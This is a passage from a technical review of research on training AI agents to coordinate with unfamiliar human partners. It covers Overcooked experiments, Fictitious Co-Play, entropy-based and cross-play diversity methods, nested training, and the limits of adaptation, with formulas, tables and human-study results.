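Premises 4 and 5 are empirical, but a proof by Zhao and colleagues shows how demanding "close enough" can be. They call two policies ε-close if, in every state, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each action differs from 1 by less than ε. If the agent scores at least C with every partner in the population, and a person's policy is ε-close to one of them, the agent scores at least C(1 − ε)ᵀ with that person in a game of T steps. In a 400-step game of Overcooked, this guarantees 67 per cent of C when ε is 0.001, but less than 2 per cent when ε is 0.01. An agent may still do well with people who differ more than this from its training partners, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

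### What designers know about people

In some tasks, designers know enough about people to make premise 2 doubtful. Suppose two players must each say "heads" or "tails" without consulting each other, and earn 1 if they say the same word. If the agent says heads with probability p and its partner does so with probability h, they match with probability

ph + (1 − p)(1 − h).

If the partner could be anything, and the designer's prior treats the two words alike, h averages 1/2, so the agent matches half the time on average whatever p is. Under both the maximin and minimax regret rules, the agent should toss a coin, because an agent that favours one word does worse than a coin toss with a partner who always says the other.

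People, however, favour heads. In an informal experiment reported by the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960, 36 of 42 people chose it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to choose it. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) later supported his view that people can coordinate on focal points, using controlled experiments with games of this kind. With partners like those in Schelling's experiment, an agent that always says heads matches 86 per cent of the time, and one that tosses a coin matches 50 per cent. Two such people choosing independently would match 76 per cent of the time.

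The designer doesn't need to know the 86 per cent figure, only that h is above 1/2, since saying heads is then best. A population of artificial partners doesn't provide even that information, however large or diverse it is. To a program trained without human data, "heads" and "tails" are only labels, and nothing in its training indicates which one people prefer.

A defender of the argument could weaken premise 2 to say that the designer doesn't know the distribution of human policies well enough to rely on a single prior. This is easier to accept, since a designer can know that people say heads without knowing whether they pass onions across a counter. But the conclusion then becomes that the designer should use what is known, for instance by giving less weight to partners who say tails, and seek robustness only to what remains unknown. The designer can learn more from recorded human play.

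*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes an obstacle that more data may not remove. If the partner is also learning, its behaviour depends on what it believes about the agent. In one classical theory, the agent's prior must therefore assign positive probability to the partner's actual beliefs about the agent's strategy. But that strategy depends on the agent's prior, so the definition of the prior is circular.

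### The price of a larger partner family

Discussing the 2019 Overcooked study soon after its release, Rohin Shah objected to premise 3, arguing that the more kinds of partner an agent must be robust to, the less well it can coordinate with them. Shah gave the example of choosing between heads and tails, where an agent can probably coordinate with a human but has no hope of coordinating with an arbitrary agent.

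For guaranteed rewards, the objection is easy to prove. Let F be a partner family and F′ a larger one that contains it. Then for every policy π,

min over σ in F′ of J(π, σ) ≤ min over σ in F of J(π, σ),

because F′ includes every partner in F. Adding partners can therefore never raise the best reward the designer can guarantee, and by the same reasoning it can never lower the smallest achievable worst-case regret.

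Over ten rounds of heads or tails, an agent can guarantee 10 matches if its only possible partner always says heads. If the partner might always say heads or always say tails, the guarantee falls to an average of 9.5, as in the matching game. If the partner could follow any policy, including tossing a coin every round, the guarantee falls to an average of 5.

A lower guarantee doesn't always mean worse results with people. An agent prepared only for "always heads" earns nothing with a person who always says tails. Adding an "always tails" partner to the family lowers the guarantee but helps the agent with this person. Shah's objection is strongest when the added partners behave in ways that people do not.

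The usual reply is that an agent can adapt to each partner instead of compromising between them. In the ten-round figures, adapting works well if the added partner always says tails, but not if the partner could follow any policy. It also fails in a one-round game.

Training with many partners may not produce an adaptive agent either. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) warn in *NestRL* that the agent may ignore its partner altogether, or learn a policy that does reasonably well with every partner without working out which one it has.

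### An agent that learns about people only by meeting them

Another participant in the 2019 discussion took adaptation further, suggesting that a powerful enough agent might not need to learn about humans at all. It could start with a simplicity prior and adapt to whatever player it met, making only a small, finite number of mistakes compared with the best hypothesis available to it.

A standard proof gives such a limit. Suppose the partner has two actions and a deterministic policy, and the agent always predicts the action favoured by the hypotheses with more total weight. Each wrong prediction then rules out hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining weight. If the true policy takes n bits to describe, it starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ and is never ruled out, so the agent can make at most about n wrong predictions.

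Shah doubted that the number of wrong predictions would be small. The proof allows 1,000 of them for a policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a standard game of Overcooked lasts only 400 steps. Shah also expected that real AI systems would not be powerful enough to use a simplicity prior, although the other participant replied that programs can approximate one surprisingly well. In any case, Shah added, an agent that updates its beliefs after watching a person *is* learning about humans.

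The other participant then narrowed the proposal to an agent that learns nothing about humans during training, and pointed out a drawback. A model trained on many kinds of human behaviour has to represent people across many situations, and its designer can find that representation and use it for planning. An agent that only adapts during play might not distinguish a person from their phone or car, which would make it harder to work out what people want. Shah largely agreed that AI systems would eventually just play well with whatever was around them, but thought that by then they would have a good concept of a human, because humans are a natural category.

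Large language models have since made another design practical. Like the models that wrote the Overcooked programs for Chirra and colleagues, they can use what they have learned about people from text, even if they have never trained on recorded play of the task.

### Mistakes that adaptation cannot undo

The proof about wrong predictions doesn't cover how much reward the agent loses from each mistake. Loftin and Oliehoek give an example in which the first mistake permanently lowers the reward the agent can earn. In every round, the agent chooses action 1 or 2, and its partner chooses 1, 2 or 3. The agent earns 2 if they match, 1 if the partner chooses 3, and 0 otherwise. One kind of partner chooses 1 until the agent first chooses 2, and from then on always chooses 3. The other kind chooses 2 until the agent first chooses 1, and from then on also always chooses 3.

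An agent that knew its partner's kind would earn 2 per round. Without that knowledge, the best average it can guarantee with either kind is 1.5, which it gets by picking an action at random and keeping to it. It can't correct a wrong pick, because by the time it discovers the mistake, the partner has switched to 3 for good. A prior would help. If the agent knew that 90 per cent of partners were of the first kind, it could earn 1.9 on average by always choosing 1.

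Loftin and Oliehoek accept that such unforgiving partners may seem unrealistic in a cooperative task. However, they find it plausible that someone would fall back on a safe but inferior routine if their partner behaved unexpectedly at the start.

A learner can also do badly with more forgiving partners, with whom it can always get the full long-run benefit of an action by sticking to it forever, whatever has happened so far. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for any learning algorithm there is such a partner with whom it does worse in the long run than the best fixed action. The partner keeps increasing how long the agent must repeat an action before the partner responds, so the agent can never tell whether it chose a bad action or gave up too soon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are enough actions, the loss can come close to 1/2 per round.

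Some ordinary learning rules are slow in a similar way. In fictitious play, a player responds to how often the other player has chosen each action. If the agent has chosen 1 a hundred times, a partner who uses this rule will not switch to 2 until the agent has chosen 2 a hundred and one times. An agent that keeps choosing 2 will eventually succeed with this partner, but one that tries each action for a fixed number of rounds, for example 50, would conclude that 2 doesn't work.

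The theorem rules out an agent that can adapt to every partner in an endless game, so a designer who relies on adaptation has to assume something about how people adapt in return. Because the theorem is about the worst partner, it doesn't show that agents will fail with typical people.

Guarantees for learning algorithms can hide this assumption. TALENTS, the agent that infers its partner's strategy during play, uses an algorithm that allows for partners who change strategy. According to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, if there are N types and the best type changes at most m − 1 times in T steps, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best sequence of types by at most a constant times

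√(T(m ln N + m ln(T/m))).

Averaged over the game, this excess shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, if changes are rare. But the loss in TALENTS measures errors in predicting the partner's actions, and the guarantee takes those actions as given. In Loftin and Oliehoek's game, an agent that triggered the switch to 3 could predict every later move perfectly and still earn only half of what it could have.

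### Partners who adapt to the agent

The argument treats each person as following one fixed policy. This is formally harmless, because a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so even a person who learns is following a single policy. The difficulty is that many training partners, unlike people, do not change their behaviour in response to the agent.

In the ten-round matching game, if both players respond to a mismatch by copying each other's last move, they swap choices and mismatch again, like two people in a corridor who both step to the same side and then both step to the other. The table shows the average number of matches if both players choose at random in the first round and keep their choice once they match.

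| Agent's response to a mismatch | Partner never changes | Partner copies the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the partner | 9.5 | 5 |
| Never change | 5 | 9.5 |
| Wait one round, then copy if still mismatched | 9 | 9.5 |

An agent trained only with partners who never change would learn to copy, scoring 9.5 in training but 5 with people who also copy. Waiting one round works well with both kinds of partner, but training gives an agent no incentive to wait unless some of its partners respond to what it does.

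Training two learning agents together would provide responsive partners, but the pair might settle on a private convention, as in self-play. *NestRL* avoids this by training agents in stages. The researchers start with hand-designed partners, each with a fixed strategy. They train a set of adaptive agents to work with these, then freeze the adaptive agents and use them as partners for the final agent. Each agent learns from partners whose policies stay fixed while it trains, so agent and partner cannot invent a private convention together.

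Biswas and colleagues tested the method in a version of Overcooked where two cooks make one of three salads. Each salad needs an ingredient from each cook, and the cooks cannot talk to each other. The adaptive agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5 per cent of episodes. The final agent instead learned to lead. It committed first in 79.6 per cent of episodes, and its partner took up the same recipe in 84 per cent of those.

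The researchers trained six network designs, once with fixed partners and once with adaptive ones, to separate the effect of the training partners from that of the network. They then tested each trained network with new adaptive partners. Success rates were 35 to 63 per cent after training with fixed partners and 68 to 92 per cent after training with adaptive ones. All six designs improved, and the improvement was significant in paired tests for four of them.

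The comparison is biased towards nested training, however, because the researchers made the test partners the same way as the adaptive training partners, changing only the random seeds. It shows that training with fixed partners prepares an agent poorly for these adaptive partners, but it doesn't show that the adaptive partners resemble people. The rival methods' scores also depend heavily on the setup. LIAM, which learns to predict its partner's observations and actions, never completed a task in the short tests the same researchers reported in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), but succeeded half the time in the later study.

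In a harder test, each partner could make only some of the salads. The final agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch what its partner did. A partner that could make that salad usually fetched the matching ingredient sooner, after a median of 12 steps instead of 29. The agent succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for rival agents trained with fixed partners. But it recovered poorly from a wrong first choice. It switched to a salad its partner could make in 61 per cent of those cases, and when it did switch, the pair finished only 21 per cent of the time.

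Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL agent and two with PACE, a rival agent that explores to identify its partner. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). The delivery rate also tended to rise during a round with NestRL, while it stayed flat with PACE. People felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive. This is direct evidence that NestRL works better with people than PACE does, but the two agents differ in both their networks and their training partners, so nested training may not account for the whole advantage.

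Biswas and colleagues also prove that nested training avoids private conventions, but the proof assumes that at each stage a single policy is a best response to every training partner. This assumption is false in the ten-round matching game, where no policy can score 10 both with a partner who always goes left and with one who always goes right. It is more plausible in the salad task, where an agent can often wait before committing to a recipe.

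Ordering the stages this way also assumes that a person adapts to a partner whose strategy is fixed, and it prepares the agent to lead that person. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt in other ways, and that their model leaves out partners who reason one step further. For example, a person who wants a different salad and has noticed that the agent tends to lead might hold out until the agent gives in.

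## Training one agent against a population of partners

The argument's last premise is that training against a diverse population finds a policy that does well across the partner family. Researchers often call this approach population-based training, but the name also refers to an older method for tuning a learning program, which need not involve partners.

### Two meanings of population-based training

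*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control how a neural network learns. A group of networks trains in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters. From time to time, a network that is doing badly copies the weights and hyperparameters of a better one, then changes the hyperparameters slightly at random. At the end, the designer keeps the best network. The paper applies the method to games and also to machine translation, where the network has no partner.

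*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* describes a version in which the three agents in the population were also one another's partners. Strouse and colleagues suspect that this population lost its diversity because it was so small, and they note that Jaderberg and colleagues had warned of poorer results with ten or fewer members.

The designer first builds the partner policies, then trains one agent to maximize its average reward across them, usually weighting the partners equally. The designer keeps this new agent rather than the best of the partners.

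### Why agents that train together become alike

In population play, a designer trains all the agents together in random pairs and then releases one of them. This saves a step, but with a shared reward it tends to destroy the diversity it relies on. Suppose that 70 per cent of the agents in the corridor keep left and 30 per cent keep right. An agent then earns 0.7 on average by keeping left and 0.3 by keeping right, so training pushes the minority to switch. Each switch makes keeping left more rewarding, until every agent keeps left. After that, no agent practises with a partner who keeps right.

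Competition has the opposite effect. If most agents in a population play rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors, those who play paper win more often, so no single choice can take over for long.

Freezing the partners, so that they stop learning, preserves their differences. As in *NestRL*, it also keeps the agent and its partner from developing a private convention together, because only the agent can adjust.

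Population play is not useless, however. With 32 agents, it performed significantly better than self-play in the experiments by Strouse and colleagues.

### Fictitious Co-Play step by step

A lot of later work builds on Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), a two-stage method that uses no human data. Strouse and colleagues named it after a method for competitive games that trains agents against past versions of their opponents.

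In the first stage, the researchers trained 32 partner agents in self-play, changing only the random seed. Each agent trained for a billion steps, and the program saved a copy every ten million steps. The researchers kept three copies of each agent: the untrained one, the finished one, and the one whose reward was closest to half the finished agent's. This gave them 96 partners from 32 training runs.

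In the second stage, the researchers froze the partners and trained a new agent with them for another billion steps. For each game, the program picked one of the 96 partners with equal probability. The agent had a recurrent network, so it could use its partner's earlier behaviour to decide what to do.

In Bayesian terms, the first stage determines which partner policies have positive probability, and the uniform draws set those probabilities. The seeds lead to different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise in Coordination Ring, in whatever proportions the learning program produces.

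Drawing uniformly from the saved stages gives the agent an untrained partner, a half-trained one or an expert, each with probability 1/3. These probabilities would be hard to defend as a forecast about people. In practice, they mean that the agent often has to do most of the task itself.

Later methods change one or both stages. Some reward the partners for differing from one another, and Zhao and colleagues also sample difficult partners more often.

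### Results with artificial partners

Strouse and colleagues tested FCP with three groups of partners that it had not encountered in training: a human proxy, untrained agents, and 60 self-play agents with different seeds, network designs and amounts of training. FCP made more deliveries than agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a cloned human model, and this held for all three groups in all five kitchens.

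The untrained agents and many of the self-play agents resembled the partners FCP trained with, so FCP's lead with them is unsurprising. The human proxy is a fairer test, and with it FCP outscored even the agent that had trained with a cloned human.

The researchers then removed the earlier stages from the pool, leaving only the 32 finished partners. They also tried partners with four different network designs. The table shows the average number of deliveries per game.

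| Test partner | FCP | Finished partners only | FCP with varied networks | Finished partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier stages cut deliveries by more than half with the human proxy and by almost nine-tenths with untrained agents. Varying the network design recovered part of the loss, but didn't help when the earlier stages were included.

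The smaller number of partners cannot explain the drop. In a separate test with the human proxy, FCP made 8.4 deliveries when its pool came from only four seeds. The 12 partners in that pool, at three skill levels, were far more useful than 32 fully trained ones. Deliveries rose to 10.2 with 16 seeds and 10.6 with 32, then levelled off, reaching 10.8 with 128.

These results suggest that variety in skill mattered more in these kitchens than a large number of conventions. They also fit the finding by Gessler and colleagues that failures in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations. A partner who wanders or stands in the way creates many situations that two experts would never reach.

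### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, and earned a bonus of ten cents for every dish served. Their partners were five types of agent: FCP, a version of FCP trained only with finished partners, and agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a model trained to imitate people. After every two games, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

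People made significantly more deliveries with FCP than with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). They also preferred it to all the others. The evidence for this preference was strong against self-play (p < 0.001) and the version trained with only finished partners (p = 0.003), weaker against population play (p = 0.011), and only just significant against the agent trained with a cloned human (p = 0.047). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes preferred another agent to FCP.

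People preferred the agent trained with a cloned human to the one trained by population play (p = 0.003), although the number of deliveries did not differ significantly between the two agents.

The recorded games suggest why FCP did well. People spent much of their time standing still, which agents rarely encounter in self-play or population play. FCP had trained with slow and inactive partners, and it moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". FCP also divided its work almost equally between the two cooking pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

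Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one game, with a known and fixed reward. Every partner in the pool had learned to pursue that reward, so training did not prepare the agent for a person with a goal other than making soup. They also chose the pool by hand, which takes time and can introduce their biases. They warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool.

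### What a single best response can fail to learn

As Biswas and colleagues warn, training may stop at a policy that does not adapt to its partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, a sender sees a random number from 1 to 4 and shows the receiver one of four letters. The receiver can guess the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or pass for 0. The receiver then sees the correct number.

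If the sender uses a different letter for each number, there are 24 possible codes. A receiver who guesses blindly loses 0.5 per round on average, so passing every time is better. But a receiver who passes only on new letters and remembers what each one meant earns about 12 over the game.

To get from the first policy to the second, the network has to learn to store each letter's meaning and use it several rounds later. Until it can do that reliably, guessing tends to lower its reward, so training can settle on a fixed policy that is safe with every partner. In the experiment, a single agent did about as well as a more adaptive method when the pool was small, but fell behind as the pool grew. Adding partners improves coverage but can make the best policy harder to learn.

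Ni and colleagues address this by training several agents, each for a group of similar partners. To measure how similar two self-play pairs are, they swap the pairs' members and divide the total score of the two mixed pairs by the total score of the original pairs. In the corridor, this ratio is 1 if both pairs keep left, and 0 if one keeps left and the other keeps right. A clustering algorithm uses these ratios to form the groups.

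During play, another network predicts what the partner intends to do, such as pick up an onion. The program uses these predictions to decide which group the partner most resembles, then follows the agent trained for that group. In Overcooked, this method outperformed a single best response by a margin that grew with the size of the pool.

### Hierarchical population training

A designer can also keep several responses inside one agent. Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, divide the agent into a manager and four to six sub-policies. Every 20 to 40 steps, the manager chooses a sub-policy to control the agent's actions. They train the manager and sub-policies jointly, partnering them with 16 self-play agents, each at three skill levels.

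The sub-policies could all end up the same, leaving the manager nothing useful to choose between. To prevent this, the manager earns an extra "influence reward" when its choice changes what the agent does. If it chooses sub-policy z in state s, this reward is

Σ π(a | s, z) · log [π(a | s, z) / π̄(a | s)],

where the sum runs over the agent's actions a, and π̄ is the average of the sub-policies, weighted by the manager's probability of choosing each. If all the sub-policies agree, the reward is 0. If there are two, equally likely, and one always goes left while the other always goes right, it is log 2, or about 0.69.

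The researchers compared the hierarchical agent with an FCP agent trained on the same pool. The table shows each agent's average score with a human proxy.

| Kitchen | FCP | Hierarchical agent | Hierarchical agent without influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 157 | 155 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 262 | 267 | 238 |
| Coordination Ring | 121 | 149 | 130 |
| Forced Coordination | 44 | 51 | 36 |
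| Counter Circuit | 39 | 48 | 21 |

The full agent scored highest in every kitchen. Without the influence reward, it scored below FCP in three of the five, so dividing an agent into a manager and sub-policies does not reliably help by itself.

In a study with 72 people, the hierarchical agent scored 19 points more than FCP on average, or almost one extra soup per game (p < 0.001), and people preferred it. The clearest gains were in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. To make the hierarchical agent learn every job, Loo and colleagues also rewarded it for handling onions and penalised it when its partner delivered a soup, in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. If FCP trained without these incentives, part of the difference in scores may come from them rather than from the agent's structure.

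### Fictitious Co-Play in 2026

FCP is still a standard baseline. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) follows the original method, with several seeds, three saved stages of each partner and uniform sampling. Newer methods generally beat FCP, but their own designers usually run the comparison, sometimes with a much smaller version of FCP than the original.

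*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates partners by penalising them for approaching certain states, which forces them to find other ways to do the task. The table compares this method's cross-play scores with those of FCP, self-play and cross-environment cooperation (CEC), a 2025 method that uses self-play in many different kitchens.

| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | CEC | State blocking |
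|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Of the seven methods tested, FCP came second in three of these kitchens and third in the other, even though it trained for only 30 million steps. In a study with 40 people, state blocking also scored highest in all five standard kitchens.

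FCP did much worse in a task where four agents must each reach a different one of four goals. It scored 987 with copies of itself but only 236 in cross-play, where state blocking scored 957. The goals can be assigned in 24 ways, so if each seed settled on one at random, even 32 seeds would cover only about 18 of them.

A small pool can miss conventions even in much simpler tasks. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared FCP with an agent trained with partners that a language model had described and then written as programs. In one task, two agents had to meet at any of four landmarks. FCP's pool came from only four seeds, which covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and FCP earned nothing with its worst test partner. The size of the pool is enough to explain the missed landmarks. If each seed settled on a landmark at random, four seeds would cover 2.7 landmarks on average, and 32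 would almost certainly cover all four. *PopGen* instead attributes the result to a tendency of self-play agents to converge on a few conventions.

More seeds might not have helped in the *Overcooked* test. All 20 self-play agents concentrated on putting onions in the pot and served almost no soup, so an agent trained with them had little reason to learn to fetch onions. When the test partner only fetched dishes and served, nobody filled the pot, and FCP scored 0. Including earlier versions of the self-play agents could not help, because those less skilled versions did the same job. The partners had barely learned the full task, so the result shows how FCP can fail with a poor pool but doesn't measure how well it works with a good one. The study did not include people.

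An agent can also learn to leave the work to others. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues study games in which players share a reward but each player's effort lowers only that player's own payoff, so the games are not strictly common-payoff. They report that FCP needed much more computing than their own method and still performed poorly.

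Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, keep FCP's seeds and saved stages but train both the partners and the final agent in many different kitchens. They tested the agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had never trained in, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It scored significantly higher than FCP, which had trained in both. By one measure, the two partner pools were about equally varied, so partner variety probably doesn't explain the difference. Training in many kitchens may explain it, but the new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which improved its cross-play scores.

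That agent appears to use what it learned about skill from partners saved at different stages of training. From its internal state, the researchers could estimate whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage, and the estimates improved as the game went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, when its partner was well trained, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot, apparently leaving the last one for the partner to add. With a less trained partner, it walked to another pot that needed only one more onion and finished that soup itself. When the researchers applied the same estimates to people, those classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked*, although the relationship was weak.

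## What makes a partner population diverse enough

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) varies its partners by using different random seeds and saved stages of training, without measuring how the resulting partners differ. Later methods define diversity in advance and train partners to have it. Depending on the definition, partners are diverse if they act differently, if they score badly with one another, or if they call for different best responses from the agent. An agent can train with a population that is very diverse by one of these measures and still learn nothing new.

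### Partners that act differently

Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training (MEP), by Zhao and colleagues, rewards partners for acting differently in the same situation. They define the diversity of n partner policies in a state s as

(1/n) Σ H(σᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ Σ KL(σᵢ, σⱼ),

where the sums run over the partners i and j. H(σᵢ) is the entropy of partner i's choice of action in that state, which is high if the partner is unpredictable. KL(σᵢ, σⱼ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ σᵢ(a | s) · log [σᵢ(a | s) / σⱼ(a | s)]. It is zero if both partners give every action the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart.

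This quantity is awkward to train on, because the divergence has no upper limit and the number of pairs grows with the square of the population. MEP instead uses a lower bound on it, the entropy of the population's average policy σ̄. Each partner trains with a copy of itself, and for taking action a in state s it receives

r(s, a) − α · log σ̄(a | s).

The added term is a bonus for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes, and α sets its size.

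Averaging the policies hides whether the variety comes from differences between partners or from randomness within each one. If one partner always keeps left in the corridor and another always keeps right, the average policy gives each side a probability of 1/2, and its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. Two partners who each toss a coin give the same entropy, although they have no habits for an agent to learn.

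The entropies Zhao and colleagues measured suggest that this happened when α was high. They trained five partners per kitchen. In their main tests, α was 0.01, except in Forced Coordination, where it was 0.04.

| Kitchen | Entropy without bonus | Entropy at the α used in the main tests | Entropy at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.971 | 1.057 | 1.127 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.120 | 1.139 | 1.364 |
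| Coordination Ring | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.996 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.970 | 1.460 | 1.703 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.988 | 1.151 | 1.791 |

Five partners who each always take the same action in a given state can reach an entropy of at most log 5, or 1.609. The populations in the last two kitchens exceeded that at α = 0.05, so their partners must have acted partly at random. In Counter Circuit, the entropy almost equalled log 6, the value for a population that chooses uniformly at random among the game's six actions. Such a population would collect about 36 points in bonuses over a 400-step game, nearly the value of two soups, without cooking anything. At the lower values of α used in the main tests, the bonus had little effect on entropy outside Forced Coordination, and in Coordination Ring the entropy fell slightly.

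### Practising more with difficult partners

The other half of MEP is prioritised sampling, which decides how often the agent meets each partner. The program ranks the n partners from 1 for the easiest to n for the hardest, according to the agent's current score with them, and chooses partner i with probability

rankᵢ^β / Σ rankⱼ^β.

Ranks are more stable than raw scores. If the probability of choosing a partner were inversely proportional to its score, a single partner with a score near zero would be chosen for almost every game.

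Zhao and colleagues set β to 3 and, like FCP, kept a beginner, a middle and a final version of each partner, for 15 partners in all. The hardest partner then appears in 23 per cent of games, and one of the five hardest appears in 79 per cent. Those five are probably the beginners, so an agent trained this way spends most of its time with partners that hardly help.

When paired with a human proxy, MEP scored higher in all five kitchens than five other methods, including a version of FCP with twice as many seeds. Removing either the entropy bonus or the prioritised sampling lowered its scores. In tests with people, MEP had the highest average score across the kitchens and did about as well as pairs of humans, although the scores for self-play and the older population-based training came from the 2019 study.

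Later comparisons have been less favourable to MEP. When Kang and colleagues retested it for their work on state blocking, it had lower cross-play scores than FCP in all four kitchens they reported, including 83 against 107 in Counter Circuit and 43 against 140 in Forced Coordination. Each method played with agents from its own other training runs, so the two faced different partners. Even so, the result gives no sign that rewarding entropy reliably improves on varying seeds and skill levels.

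### Differences that do not matter to the agent

Partners with consistent habits can also differ in ways that don't matter to the agent. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work the same way but walk different routes. A cook from one pair could join the other with no loss in performance. A diversity measure based on actions rates the pairs as entirely different because the cooks take different actions at almost every step.

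In a small game called Blind Bandits, each player makes a series of choices between left and right without seeing the other's choices. Many conventions lead to an outcome called S, and they are all compatible with one another. Only one convention leads to the other outcome, G, and it is incompatible with the rest. ADAP, a method that rewards differences in action probabilities, usually filled its population with different ways of reaching S. An agent trained with that population would never learn to work with a partner who aims for G.

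This criticism is weaker in Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues blamed many failures on unfamiliar situations, and a partner who takes an odd route creates some of those situations during training. Training with such a partner can help a neural network carry out the best plan even when the partner's route doesn't change what that plan is.

### Partners that score badly with one another

Sarkar and colleagues propose judging a new partner by its cross-play score. If it already works well with an existing partner, adding it is redundant. Their method, CoMeDi, adds partners one at a time, and the basic objective for partner n is to maximise

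J(σₙ, σₙ) − α · max J(σₙ, σ),

where the maximum runs over the partners σ already in the population. The new partner must do well with its own copy and badly with its most compatible predecessor. In Blind Bandits, once the population contains a convention that reaches S, every other route to S scores zero at α = 1. The second partner therefore learned to reach G.

The formula has a Bayesian justification. Suppose that, for each person it met, an agent could use whichever convention in the population suited that person best. Adding σₙ would raise its average score by at least

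p(σₙ) · [J(σₙ, σₙ) − max J(σₙ, σ)],

where p(σₙ) is the probability that a person follows the new convention. Sarkar and colleagues drop p(σₙ) from the training objective, since nobody can calculate it during training. What remains treats a convention that no human would ever use as no less valuable than a common one.

Sabotage by secret handshake is the extreme case of such a convention. For example, a cook might begin every game by leaving a plate in a strange place, then do nothing else unless its partner picks the plate up. A copy of that cook picks it up, so the pair loses almost nothing in self-play. But the cook scores close to zero in cross-play, even if it makes soup exactly as everyone else does.

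### Mixed-play as a repair for sabotage

CoMeDi's remedy, mixed-play, makes the secret signal unreliable. In each mixed-play game, the program picks a random moment. Before that moment, it draws both players' actions from a mixture of self-play and cross-play. Afterwards, the new partner plays with its own copy and earns the normal reward, and only this later part counts towards training. A cook whose plate nobody has picked up may now be in a game where cooperation pays, so giving up costs reward. The full objective is

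J(σₙ, σₙ) − α · J(σₙ, σ*) + β · J_M(σₙ, σ*),

where σ* is the most compatible existing partner, J_M is the reward from the later part of mixed-play games, and β is its weight.

Sarkar and colleagues tested different weights in Balance Beam, a game on a line of five spaces. Both players must move at every step, and they earn a high reward for landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention to emerge suited a hand-written partner that favoured the right, so a useful second convention would suit one that favoured the left.

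| Weight β | Score with own copy | Score with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with left-preferring partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the new partner had the lowest cross-play score and so looked the most diverse, but its score was low partly because it jumped off the line. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, it scored perfectly with its own copy and achieved the best score with the left-preferring partner. At a weight of 1, the new convention followed the same path as the old one in 24 per cent of cross-play games, because the incentive to cooperate had begun to cancel the incentive to differ.

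The researchers then trained agents for Coordination Ring and tested them with 25 people. The agent trained with CoMeDi's population scored 3.68 on average. The version without mixed-play scored 2.48, the ADAP agent 2.24 and the self-play agent 2.08. People who played with an expert human averaged 3.25, and only CoMeDi exceeded that (p = 0.045). The large gap between CoMeDi and the version without mixed-play is good evidence that sabotage in the training population harms an agent's play with people.

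The same study is one of the few to check which of the generated conventions people actually used, and it found that they used them very unevenly. CoMeDi had produced eight conventions. Of 5,000 situations recorded in games with people, 2,349 clearly fitted one of them. Half of those fitted the first convention, which ordinary self-play had produced, while a quarter fitted the third and 15 per cent fitted the eighth. Three of the conventions fitted almost none of the situations. Twenty of the 25 participants followed the first convention more than any other, though nobody followed a single convention throughout.

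### Partners that call for different responses

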